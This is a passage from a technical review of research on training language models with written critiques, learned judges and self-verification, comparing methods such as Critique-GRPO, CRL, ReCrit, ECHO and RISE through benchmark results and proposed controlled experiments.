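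A 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model trained with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic improved from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. On 121 held-out science questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic started at 38.2%, peaked at 42.7% after the sixth of ten passes through the data, and ended at 39.3%.

Jin and colleagues compare each trained policy only with its own starting point. The outcome filter requires labels showing which revisions are correct, and a developer who has those labels could also use them as a verifiable reward. The results show that a weak critic can contribute to training, but they don't show that its written feedback improved the policy more than using the labels as scores would have.

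### Practice at correcting answers

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, compare written feedback with scores more directly. They trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems with a verifiable reward until it stopped improving, then continued training it with a critic. The policy answers, the critic accepts the answer or gives feedback, and the policy revises. The loop ends when the critic accepts an answer or the rounds run out, and the policy receives a rule-based reward if its last answer is correct.

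The critic is a second copy of the model and stays frozen while the policy trains. It learned to give feedback by imitating a version of itself that could see the reference solution, but it doesn't see one when it gives feedback to the policy.

After this training, the policy's first attempts improved even without a critic. Accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems, which the original model had failed in all 32 attempts. On problems the original model solved less than 20% of the time, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Continuing the ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps brought no gain. A step with several rounds of feedback normally takes more computation, but this matters less here because the ordinary training had already levelled off.

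The result is surprising because the update never trains the model to give a revision as its answer to the question alone. Song and colleagues' two-attempt GRPO is similar, but it did little to improve first attempts on four of the five tests above. The two studies used different models, tasks and numbers of rounds, so it is unclear why their results differ.

Wu and Raghunathan also varied who had access to the reference solutions. The table shows average first-attempt accuracy across both sets of problems.

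| Training | Uses reference solutions | First-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | No | 23.7 |
| Loop with the policy's own feedback | No | 29.8 |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | Yes | 29.1 |
| Loop with the trained critic | Yes | 31.2 |

Most of the improvement therefore needed only the correct final answers that ordinary training also used, not a trained critic or a reference solution. The trained critic made more difference when the policy could also read feedback during use. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 43.3% with the trained critic and 39.4% with the policy's own feedback.

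No training run used a loop that returned only "incorrect", so some of the gain in first attempts may come from practice at trying again rather than from the content of the feedback.

### Separating the text from the second attempt

Asking the policy to revise gives it another attempt and often implies that its first answer was wrong. Both can improve the answer without any explanation of the error. In the RCO experiments on grade-school mathematics, for example, revising without a critique produced most of the gain that models made with an untrained critic.

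*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question in web programming. In its system, WebLoop, one model writes a web page, critiques the code and revises it, and a browser tests the first and final versions. Each critique earns credit for identifying which requirements the page fails. Later in training, it also earns the average reward of the revisions that follow it minus the reward of the original page. An empty critique could score above zero on this second measure, since revising may help by itself. But GRPO compares several critiques of the same page, so this effect gives an empty critique no advantage over the others.

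A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model improved by 11.3 points to 41.5 on WebRise and by 15.4 points to 38.9% on WebGen-Bench, two tests of whether generated pages work. Its first drafts also improved, and Meng and colleagues report that an extra revision pass alone doesn't explain the gain. They also report that training on the whole loop worked better than training only to generate or only to refine.

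Wu and Raghunathan isolated the effect of the text differently, by giving a fixed policy the true verdict on each answer and varying only the accompanying feedback. Feedback from an untrained critic raised final-round accuracy on the hard problems by 5.2 points compared with the sentence "Your solution appears to be incorrect", and feedback from the trained critic raised it by another 3.2. The text therefore helped the policy more than the verdict alone, at least while the policy could read it.

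If a critique's content matters, a critique of a different answer should help less. Jin and colleagues tested this by reusing one critique for all 16 of Phi-4's answers to a question. They counted a question as solved if any of the 16 final answers was correct. The "harmful" critiques had earlier turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and were used where one existed.

| Critique | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
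|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| A separate critique of each answer | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| One random critique, reused | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| One harmful critique, reused | 83.3 | 88.0 |

Mismatched critiques did help less, and on the science questions in GPQA harmful ones removed the benefit. On IFEval, however, even harmful critiques kept about four fifths of the gain. Much of that gain must have come from the second attempt, and the experiment had no revision without a critique for comparison. The measure also misses damage, because a question still counts as solved when a critique makes 15 of 16 correct answers wrong. *Critique-Guided Distillation* also raises the question of whether unrelated critiques would do as well.

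Access to correct answers differs just as much between methods:

| Method | Critic | Does the critic see the correct answer? | Other use of correct answers or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-GRPO | GPT-4o | Yes | Reward |
| Self-distillation and feedback prediction | Qwen3, 235B | No | Reward |
| On-policy critique distillation | Smaller model of the same family | No | Filtering critiques |
| Self-Trained Verification | Copy of the policy's base model | Only while learning to critique | Reward |
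| WebLoop | The policy itself | No | Reward |

### Following a wrong critique

A policy that learns to use critiques may also learn to follow mistaken ones. A verifiable reward discourages this during training, because changing a correct answer to a wrong one earns 0. On-policy critique distillation also discards critiques that lead to wrong revisions. Feedback prediction has neither safeguard, so the policy learns to reproduce mistaken critiques along with sound ones. A learned judge that scores the revisions may also make the same mistake as the critic.

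Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, train models to tell when to change an answer. The model answers a science question, receives feedback and answers again. The feedback opposes the first answer, supports it or asks for a check, and Xu and colleagues choose among these at random. It contains no information about the question, so the model can't simply follow it. The reward depends on how the answer changes:

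- wrong to right: +1
- right and still right: +0.6
- right to wrong: −1
- wrong and still wrong: −0.1

A reward for only the final answer can hide harmful changes, because a model that fixes ten wrong answers and ruins ten right ones keeps the same accuracy. ReCrit's reward is 1.6 lower when the model abandons a right answer than when it keeps it, and 1.1 higher when the model fixes a wrong answer than when it leaves it. On a question with two options, a model rewarded only for the final answer should keep its first choice if that choice is more than 50% likely to be right. ReCrit's weights lower that threshold to 41%.

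The problem also affects large models. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-max on biomedical questions fell from 51.2% to 48.8% after feedback. ReCrit raised average accuracy after feedback from 38.2% to 51.5% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the 9-billion-parameter version. Part of this gain may come from two other components, a warm-up on the answer format and a separate model that writes the final answer. In ReCrit's ablations, however, rewarding only the final answer led to little net improvement from the first answer to the second.

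ReCrit teaches a model to resist pressure that comes with no argument. A critic used in training usually gives reasons, and a false claim about one step of a long proof is harder to dismiss than a general objection. A stronger test would mix sound critiques with equally detailed false ones and count how often the model changes a wrong answer to a right one and a right answer to a wrong one.

### A comparison on equal terms

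A decisive experiment would give the score-only method as much computation as the critique method. In Critique-GRPO, the models write 21 texts for each question (seven answers, seven critiques and seven revisions), while the GRPO runs used for comparison sample eight answers. If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer 34% of the time, and a group of 21 does 66% of the time. More sampling could therefore replace many critiques on moderately hard questions. If the chance is 0.1%, the larger group raises the probability of a correct answer only from 0.8% to 2.1%, so any real advantage of written feedback should be greatest on such questions. Tokens would measure computation better than texts, because critiques and answers differ in length.

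The methods would also need equal access to the correct answers. If the critic sees only the final answer, the score-only method can use it to compute rewards. If the critic sees a full solution, another copy of the policy should train on that solution directly. A third version of the experiment would use the correct answers only in the final evaluation, to match tasks such as writing essays or giving advice, where training has no answer key.

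In each version, the researchers would train copies of the same policy with a score alone, a revision without feedback, a revision after "incorrect", a revision after a critique of another answer, and a revision after the matching critique. They would then test the copies' first attempts at new questions, with no critic present. If training with the matching critique beat training with only "incorrect" by a clear margin, the policy would have learned something from the text that it did not learn from the score. If the margin disappeared whenever the critic did not have the correct answer, the benefit would have come from that answer.

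## Does learning to critique make a model better at answering?

A model trained on GPT-4o's critiques may improve because it practises finding errors or because it copies GPT-4o's reasoning. Reinforcement learning can separate these two causes. The model writes its own critique of an answer, without seeing a teacher's explanations, and its reward depends on whether its final verdict is right. If it then answers new questions better, the improvement can't come from copying a teacher.

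### Rewarding only the verdict

Each training example consists of a question x, an answer y and a label c* that records whether the answer is correct. The model reads x and y, writes a critique and ends with a verdict c. Critique reinforcement learning (CRL) has the objective

maximise E[R], where R = 1 if c = c* and R = 0 otherwise

E averages over the examples and over the critiques the model might write. CRL trains a model in nearly the same way as RM-R1 and other reasoning judges, and it has the same weakness, because a critique with the right verdict gets the full reward even if its reasoning is wrong. But the CRL researchers also test whether the trained judge can solve problems itself.

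In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced the name CRL and applied the method to programming. They took about 23,000 problems with tests and turned some of them into critique tasks, in which the policy judges whether a program written by a larger Qwen coding model is correct. A program counts as correct if it passes more than 80% of its tests, a loose threshold that allows for tests that time out. On the remaining problems, the policy writes its own program, and its reward is the share of tests that program passes. The larger model solved 32.2% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 43.7% for the 4-billion-parameter policy, so the policy was not learning from a stronger programmer.

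Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, trained a model that answers questions about images. It sees an image, a question and two answers from other models, and decides which answer is better or whether they are equally good. The reward is

R = 0.9 × R_preference + 0.1 × R_format

R_preference is 1 if the verdict matches the preference label. R_format is 1 if the model writes its reasoning first and then marks its verdict in the required way. The researchers discarded the explanations that a GPT model had written for the 40,000 pairs. Some of the preference labels also came from GPT models, so the policy could still learn a stronger model's preferences, though not its reasoning.

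Chen and colleagues, who had found that learning to answer did little for self-checking, also tested the reverse by training Qwen2.5 models to judge their own answers to mathematics problems. At each step, the current model answers 128 questions eight times each, and a program marks each answer correct or incorrect. The researchers discard questions that the model always gets wrong, then select 128 answers, half of them correct, for the model to judge. Without this balance, a model could earn a high reward by always giving the more common verdict. The objective is the one above, with no reward for the answers themselves.

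### Can judging replace practice at answering?

The table compares models trained only to judge with models trained only to answer. The figures are average scores on tests of answering.

| Experiment | Starting model | Answers judged | Untrained | Trained to answer | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-Coder (programming) | Qwen3, 4B | Another model's | 44.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 (images and video) | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Other models' | 53.4 | 56.7 | 56.4 |
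| Self-verification (mathematics) | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Its own | Not given | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| Self-verification (mathematics) | Qwen2.5, 3B | Its own | Not given | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| Self-verification (mathematics) | Qwen2.5, 7B | Its own | Not given | 38.9 | 38.4 |

The models trained to judge answered nearly as well as the models trained to answer in all but two cases, where they did better. This is surprising because they were never rewarded for solving problems.

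The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model also wrote much shorter answers after learning to judge, averaging 1,152 tokens compared with 4,458 after learning to answer. Its average score was nearly the same after either kind of training, but the results varied by test. Learning to judge led to lower scores than learning to answer on AMC 2023 (59.7% compared with 65.3%) and AIME 2025 (11.7% compared with 18.1%), but higher scores on MATH-500 (74.7% compared with 70.9%) and AIME 2024 (19.4% compared with 16.3%). The two AIME tests have only 30 questions each, so their opposite results may partly be chance.

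Chen and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include scores for the untrained models, so training to answer and training to judge could have produced matching results because both worked well or because neither helped much. A separate test of the smallest model suggests modest gains. With majority voting on MATH-500, it scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after learning to answer and 55.2% after learning to judge.

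In programming, critique tasks worked best as a supplement to ordinary tasks. Ruan and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the share of critique tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.7% with no critique tasks, 47.2% with 20%, 46.2% with 50% and 44.5% with critique tasks alone. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.0% before this training, 49.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 51.5% after training with 20% critique tasks.

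One of the five scores in these averages comes from LiveCodeBench, which the researchers also used to choose each model's best checkpoint. Without that score, the smaller model averages 42.5% untrained and 43.0%, 44.3%, 43.8% and 41.4% with the four mixtures. The order is the same, but the 20% mixture's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.2. The mixture also helped on four kinds of logic puzzle that the training didn't cover, where the model averaged 46.7% untrained, 48.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 52.8% with critiques included.

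The evidence that the critique-only model is worse than the untrained one is weaker. Its average is lower mainly because of BigCodeBench-Hard, where the score fell from 20.9% to 17.6%, a difference of about five of the test's 148 problems. Without this test, the critique-only model would average 51.2% and the untrained model 50.8%. It's safer to conclude that training on critique tasks alone left the model's performance about the same.

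### Format, random rewards and other explanations

A model trained to judge also learns to reason before answering. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by telling the untrained model to think before answering, and by training another copy with the format reward alone, which taught it to think first but didn't reward correct verdicts.

| Tests | Untrained | Told to think first | Format reward only | Full reward |
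|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Image reasoning | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 |
| Charts | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Video | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| Judging answers | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.1 |

The paper reports that the overall average rose from 54.28 to 57.38, a gain of 3.1 points. The 5.7% in its abstract is the relative increase. That average includes the two tests of judging, which the training targets directly. On the other 22 tests, the individual scores average 53.4 before training, 54.0 with the format reward alone and 56.4 with the full reward.

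Thinking first therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gain in answering. On tests that need reasoning, it accounts for more, about half of the gain in image reasoning and nearly half in video. On general questions and charts, thinking first slightly lowered the scores, so all of the improvement there came from learning to judge.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the pairs taught the model to look more carefully, because it had to identify which answer described something that wasn't in the image. In one example consistent with this, a bar chart shows the highest-grossing films in North America in 2018, and the question is whether *Avengers: Infinity War* came first. The untrained model reads that film's bar, 679 million dollars, and answers yes, while a version of the trained model also reads the bar for *Black Panther*, 700 million dollars, and answers no.

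When the researchers trained the same starting model to imitate GPT's discarded explanations for the 40,000 pairs, its overall average fell to 53.56. Critique fine-tuning in mathematics had the opposite effect. One possible reason is that GPT's explanations rated answers on five fixed criteria, whereas GPT-4o's critiques of mathematics worked through the problem.

Another possibility is that reinforcement learning helps regardless of what it rewards. In a control experiment on logic problems in *VeriLogic* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 90.00% before reinforcement learning, 92.70% after training with real rewards and 91.94% after training with random ones. Random rewards produced about 70% of the gain from real ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that gains in mathematics and code depend little on the training questions or the kind of reward. Training on chat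 requests with a learned reward model nearly matched training on mathematics with a verifiable reward.

If many kinds of reinforcement learning give similar gains, then finding that training to judge works as well as training to answer is weaker evidence that critique itself teaches a model to solve problems. The format-only run in the image experiment partly controls for this, because it used the same pairs and algorithm but didn't reward correct verdicts. The programming and mathematics experiments have no such control. Their strongest evidence is that adding critique tasks beat ordinary reinforcement learning of the same length, since any general benefit of reinforcement learning should appear in both runs.

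A control with random verdict labels would be easy to run. The model would read the same answers and write the same kind of critiques, but half the labels would be wrong, so the reward would contain no information about which answers were correct.

### Results on other and larger models

Chen and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters, which they list as a limitation. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model judged solutions to mathematics problems. It had written some of the solutions itself, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had written the rest. Each problem had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. One version trained on answering alone for 250 steps, and another trained on judging for 145 steps and then on answering for 105.

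| Measure | Before training | Answering only | Judging only | Judging, then answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, five mathematics tests | 74.0 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 79.8 |
| Accuracy, five other tests | 74.5 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| Tokens per mathematics answer | 22,600 | 23,400 | 22,400 | 14,800 |

Training only on judging again matched training on answering in mathematics. Outside mathematics it scored 4.1 points higher, helped by a rise from 80.6% to 85.9% on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions. Training on judging mathematics solutions also raised the LiveCodeBench score from 57.4% to 61.4%, while training on answering raised it only to 58.2%. Unlike the experiments on smaller models, this one includes the untrained scores, so it is better evidence that learning to judge can improve answering in mathematics.

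Replications of the image experiment on three other models produced smaller gains than the original Qwen model's 3.0 points. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model gained 1.2 points on 20 tests after training on the same pairs. Two versions of MiMo-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well about images, gained 0.9 and 1.1 points, excluding the judging tests. Stronger models may have less to learn from these pairs, although the Llama model started with the lowest scores of all.

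Results are less consistent on how to combine practice at judging with practice at answering. In the 30-billion-parameter experiment, training on judging first added 3.7 points over training on answering alone. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it added 1.4 and 0.6 points for the two smaller models but lowered the largest model's score by 0.2. Alternating between phases of judging and answering worked better, adding 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points respectively. In the image experiment, training on judging first gave a score of 56.5, slightly below answering alone, while the reverse order gave 57.5.

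Mixing both tasks throughout training gave the best result in programming but lowered the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average from 38.9% to 37.2%, so no schedule was best in every experiment. In the image experiment, the combined versions had more training data than the single-task versions, so their gains don't show that the order alone helped. In all these schedules, the rewards come from rules or preference labels, and the model's verdicts are never used to reward its own answers.

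### Why critique alone worked in some experiments and not others

The programming experiment differs from the others in several ways at once, so any explanation is conjecture.

The effect on answering may depend on whose answers the model judges. The mathematics models judged their own latest answers, so they practised finding the errors they were currently making. The programming model judged another model's programs, which may contain different errors. *V1* (2026) supports this idea for self-checking. It trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs and to choose between pairs of them, using either programs the model has just written or programs collected before training. The version trained on fresh programs did better on every benchmark when choosing among its own programs. But this can't fully explain whether answering improves, because the image model judged only other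 models' answers and still improved.

Ruan and colleagues suggest that too much critique practice makes a model better suited to judging than to writing long solutions. Training a model only to write "correct" or "wrong" might therefore hurt its programming more than its mathematics, because a program has to handle every detail correctly, while a mathematics test usually checks only the final answer. This fits the drop on BigCodeBench-Hard, but not the result on LiveCodeBench, where the critique-only model scored 56.6%, the same as the model trained only to write programs.

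The labels were also less reliable in programming. A program that fails one test in ten is wrong but counts as correct under the 80% threshold, so the policy loses its reward for finding a real bug. Chen, Duo and their colleagues balanced correct and incorrect answers, but the description of the programming experiment includes no such step.

The starting model is another possible explanation. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already reasoned at length before it answered, and even ordinary reinforcement learning added only 0.9 points. With so little room for improvement, a small loss on one test can cancel the benefit. But the 30-billion-parameter model, also from the Qwen3 family, did gain from judging alone, so a strong starting model doesn't rule out a benefit.

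The effect on length also varied between experiments. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training a model to judge made its answers shorter. They attribute this to the model recognizing mistakes better, so that it does less needless checking. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into half-finished solutions. The model trained to judge recovered from these errors more often than the untrained model or the one trained to answer. In programming, however, adding critique tasks made the reasoning longer.

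The 30-billion-parameter experiment suggests another explanation for the short answers. Training the model to judge hardly changed the length of its mathematics answers, which became shorter only when it went on to practise answering. Some of the difference in length at 7 billion parameters may therefore exist only because practice at answering had made the other model's solutions longer. Token counts from the untrained model would show whether this happened, but Chen and colleagues don't include them in their comparison.

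### Learning to answer does not reliably teach judging

Learning to answer improves a model's judging less reliably than learning to critique improves its answering. The table shows how accurately models judged answers after each kind of training. The Qwen2.5 models judged math solutions written by a DeepSeek model, and Qwen2.5-VL chose between answers about images.

| Model | Untrained | Trained to answer | Trained to judge |
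|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 61.3 | 57.2 | 68.1 |

Training to answer made two of the four models worse at judging and barely changed how well the third judged. The fourth, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, learned to judge almost as well by answering as by judging. The asymmetry is therefore only a tendency, and it may weaken as models get better at the task.

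Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so it may seem odd that learning to judge should help answering more than learning to answer helps judging. *The Future of Facts* (2026) relates the greater ease of checking to human memory, where recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, and to problems in computer science whose solutions are easier to check than to find. It also cites cases in which language models answer better than they verify.

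One likely reason for the asymmetry is that judging a solution often requires solving part of the problem. For example, to find the error in "17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398", a model has to work out 17 × 4. A model that practises answering sees only its own attempts and never has to say whether a finished solution is wrong.

Training on critiques could also, in principle, teach a model something about problems it can't yet solve. When a policy almost never solves a problem, the answers in a group are usually all wrong, so GRPO rarely has anything to learn from. If the same policy can judge answers to that problem correctly 60% of the time, a group of eight critiques contains both right and wrong verdicts 98% of the time, which gives GRPO a reward signal.

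But a policy that guesses would also produce mixed groups, and reinforcing lucky guesses teaches it nothing. Chen and colleagues discard questions that the model always gets wrong, and Duo and colleagues favour problems that the model sometimes solves. Their results therefore provide little evidence about problems the model can't solve, where this advantage would matter most.

### Choosing among its own answers

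A model that can judge answers might also improve its results after training by writing several and picking the best. LLaVA-Critic-R1 wrote 128 answers to each question, then compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament. Averaged over five tests, its accuracy rose from 54.9% with one answer to 64.0%. A majority vote over the same answers reached 58.3%, and the untrained Qwen model, acting as judge in the same tournament, reached 59.4%. Training the judge therefore added 4.6 points. At least one of the 128 answers was correct 93.9% of the time, so a better judge could raise accuracy much further.

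The same idea failed for Critique-Coder. The 4-billion-parameter model wrote ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and 64 critiques of each program, but choosing the program with the most favourable verdicts brought no improvement. After training to critique, Chen and colleagues' smallest model gained slightly from adding its own verdicts to a majority vote. Its score rose from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench, but did not change on Minerva. Before training, or after training to answer, the model's verdicts had mostly made no difference or made the vote worse.

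Ruan and colleagues argue that CRL improves the reasoning that leads to an answer, and that a model can't reliably judge a finished answer without seeing that reasoning. This fits the earlier result that critique fine-tuning improved first answers but not self-correction. However, in training, Ruan and colleagues also had the model critique finished programs without seeing the reasoning behind them. The main difference at test time was that the model had written the programs itself.

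Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, offer a possible explanation from a study of 37 models. They measure the benefit of a judge as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 correct and 20 wrong, so 73% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 13 points over the policy's 60%. If the judge accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 3 points. A judge that accepts every answer produces no gain, even if most of its verdicts are correct because the policy rarely makes mistakes.

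Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging those of other model families. A judge was more likely to accept a wrong answer the more it resembled what the judge would write. Reasoning training raised the rate at which Qwen models accepted their own wrong answers, although it made them better at judging other families' answers.

Lu and colleagues also searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check". Qwen3 models used them in 96% of answers, and Qwen2.5 models in only 1% to 2%. A model that has already checked its work may gain little from checking again. This fits the conflicting results, since Critique-Coder starts from Qwen3 and the two models that benefited start from Qwen2.5 models. The explanation is still conjecture, because Lu and colleagues tested neither the image model nor any model after critique training, and a phrase like "let me check"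 doesn't prove that the model then checked its work.

The form of the judgment may explain part of the difference. LLaVA-Critic-R1 compares two answers side by side, so it can check for errors where they disagree. Critique-Coder judges each program alone and can repeat the same mistake in all 64 critiques. To test how much this matters, Critique-Coder could compare its programs in pairs, and LLaVA-Critic-R1 could judge its answers one at a time.

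### The missing experiment

All these experiments compare training a model to critique with training it to answer. Like the main experiment on critique fine-tuning, they don't compare either with using the same labels to train an external judge or critic.

The 40,000 image pairs would suit such a comparison because, like most real requests, they have preferences but no answer key. One copy of the policy would learn to judge the pairs, as LLaVA-Critic-R1 did. A second would answer the same questions and learn from the scores of an external judge, which would be trained on the same pairs and then frozen. A third would revise its answers using critiques from an external critic trained on those pairs, then learn from the revisions that the critic preferred to the originals. A fourth would learn to judge pairs with random labels, to measure the effect of reinforcement learning by itself.

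Giving each method the same number of training steps would not make the comparison fair, because the methods can generate different amounts of text per step. *FABSVer* (2026) reports that separate checking increases the number of texts from N × k to N × k × (1 + m), for N questions, k answers to each question and m judgments of each answer. For 1,000 questions with eight answers each, one judgment per answer raises the total from 8,000 texts to 16,000, and a revision of every answer would raise it to 24,000. Chen and colleagues' method also requires extra text, because the model has to write 1,024 answers at each step before it writes 1,024 critiques. The budget should therefore include these texts and the training of the external judge and critic.

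The comparison should also cover several budgets, because critique training might produce better answers than training with an external judge on a small budget and worse ones on a large budget. LLaVA-Critic-R1's answers improved until about step 350 of its training on fixed pairs and then got worse. An external judge needs more resources at the start but doesn't depend on a fixed set of answers. At every budget, human raters should again compare the copies' first answers without knowing how each copy was trained.

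## Should the critic be fixed, trained alongside the policy, or the same model?

A judge or critic can stay fixed while the policy trains, learn alongside it as a second model, or share its weights. A fixed evaluator is the simplest option and applies the same standard throughout. But it learned from the mistakes of an earlier policy, and the policy makes different mistakes as it trains. In the Caddie experiments, a critic trained for the original agent helped the improved agent far less than a new critic did. A second model that keeps learning can adapt to such changes, but it needs more memory and training. Sharing weights avoids the need for a second model, but every update to the policy also changes the evaluator.

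### Advice that goes out of date

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) trained a policy and a critic together on four kinds of agent tasks: online shopping (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and questions that require searching (DeepSearch). Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed failed attempts from early, middle and late in training, and the most common causes of failure changed in all four environments. The critic's advice changed too. In WebShop, the share of critiques giving only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, while the share pointing to a precise error rose from 13% to 42%.

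In their method, ECHO, the policy attempts a task and an external reward model scores the attempt. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, and the policy tries again once with each. GRPO updates the policy on the scores of the new attempts, and updates the critic on

critic reward = ln((1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁))

where s₀ is the score before the critique and s₁ the score after it, both at most 1. An improvement from 0.1 to 0.15 earns 0.05, and one from 0.9 to 0.95 earns 0.29. The formula is meant to keep the critic looking for small flaws in good attempts. GRPO cancels part of this effect, because all eight critiques concern the same attempt and therefore share the same s₀. What remains is a stretched scale for s₁, on which the last steps towards a perfect score count for more.

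Early in WebShop training, a second attempt gained 6.54 points on average with a critique and 0.81 without one. Late in training, the gains were 7.54 and 0.23, so the critic stayed useful after plain retries had almost stopped helping. However, the critic saw the official scoring of the first attempt, which plain retries did not use, and the comparison doesn't include a critic that had stopped learning.

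A separate experiment froze the critic and left the rest of ECHO unchanged. The table shows the final scores.

| Environment | Qwen3-4B: GRPO | Frozen critic | Updated critic | Qwen2.5-7B: GRPO | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| SciWorld | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
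| DeepSearch | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Average | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 79.0 |

Freezing the critic lowered the average by 8.3 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger one, leaving both slightly below ordinary GRPO. Much of the drop came from SciWorld. In five of the other six cases, a frozen critic was still at least slightly better than no critic.

The drop probably has two causes. Some of the frozen critic's advice may have gone stale. Some may also have been poor from the start, because ECHO's critic starts from the same model as the policy and never learns to critique if it is frozen at the start. The WebShop training curve does suggest staleness, since the run with the frozen critic looked strong early and fell behind later. Isolating that effect would require training the critic first and freezing it partway through. Updating the critic added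 fairly little time, as ECHO took only about 15% longer than GRPO.

### Advice the policy can follow

A critic may also need to account for what its policy can do. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) compared critics of different sizes on the writing benchmark WritingBench. A judge rated the larger critics' critiques more highly, but they improved the same policy's revisions only slightly more than the smaller critics' critiques did. Larger policies gained more from identical critiques.

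Kim and colleagues therefore reward a critique for the change it causes in the current policy's answer. Their judge, gpt-oss-120b, receives the request, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It scores the critique from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the policy followed the advice and whether that aspect of the answer improved. If a critique asks for a clearer ending and the policy improves only the opening, the critique should get a low score, even though the answer is better.

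Training alternates between the two models. The critic learns with GRPO while the policy stays fixed. The policy then learns through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer (here, a successful revision) relative to a rejected one (the policy's first attempt).

| How Qwen3-8B trained | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.33 |
| Critiques from an untrained gpt-oss-120b | 75.41 |
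| Critiques from an 8B critic trained once | 75.96 |
| Critic and policy updated in turn, three rounds | 76.72 |

The alternating updates added 0.76 points, a small part of the total gain. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, at least two of three raters preferred the three-round policy for 36 prompts and the single-round policy, whose critic was trained once, for 5. Fresher training data, rather than the newer critic, could explain the difference. In the single round, all 6,000 pairs of answers came from the untrained policy, whereas each of the three rounds collected 2,000 pairs from the latest policy. No run combined fresh data with a critic trained only once.

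Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence that a critic should fit its policy. They trained three copies of the same critic with the same budget, each on the revisions of a different policy, and used each to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained on revisions by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score by 2.29 points, the one trained on Qwen3-4B's revisions by 2.75, and the one trained on Qwen3-8B's own revisions by 3.63. The two critics fitted to weaker policies therefore produced 63% and 76% of the matched critic's gain.

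The content of the critiques also mattered. Before any policy training, revising with the matched critic's advice improved answers by 2.78 points, compared with 0.97 for revising with no critique and 0.55 for revising with a critique written for a different answer.

Neither ECHO nor this method protects against a biased evaluator, because the critic and the policy both learn from the same evaluator. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 revisions, it picked the same best critique as gpt-oss-120b for 89.5% of the prompts. This agreement makes it less likely that the choice of best critique reflects a quirk of one judge, but both judges could still overrate the same kind of writing.

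### One model as policy and judge

If a rule can check the answers, a model can learn to judge them with little extra work, because the rule's score for an answer is also the correct verdict on it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) use this in RISE, the method in *Trust, But Verify*. At each step, a Qwen2.5 model answers 1,024 mathematics problems eight times each. A rule gives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The model then critiques 128 of these answers and predicts their scores, and it earns a reward when a prediction matches the rule's score.

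*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to models that read text and images. It turns each model's answers into exercises in judging one answer, choosing between two, and correcting a wrong one. *V1* has a model rate two of its own programs side by side and rewards ratings that agree with the programs' test results.

The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with the same training plus practice at judging. The figures for RISE and SPARK are averages over several tests.

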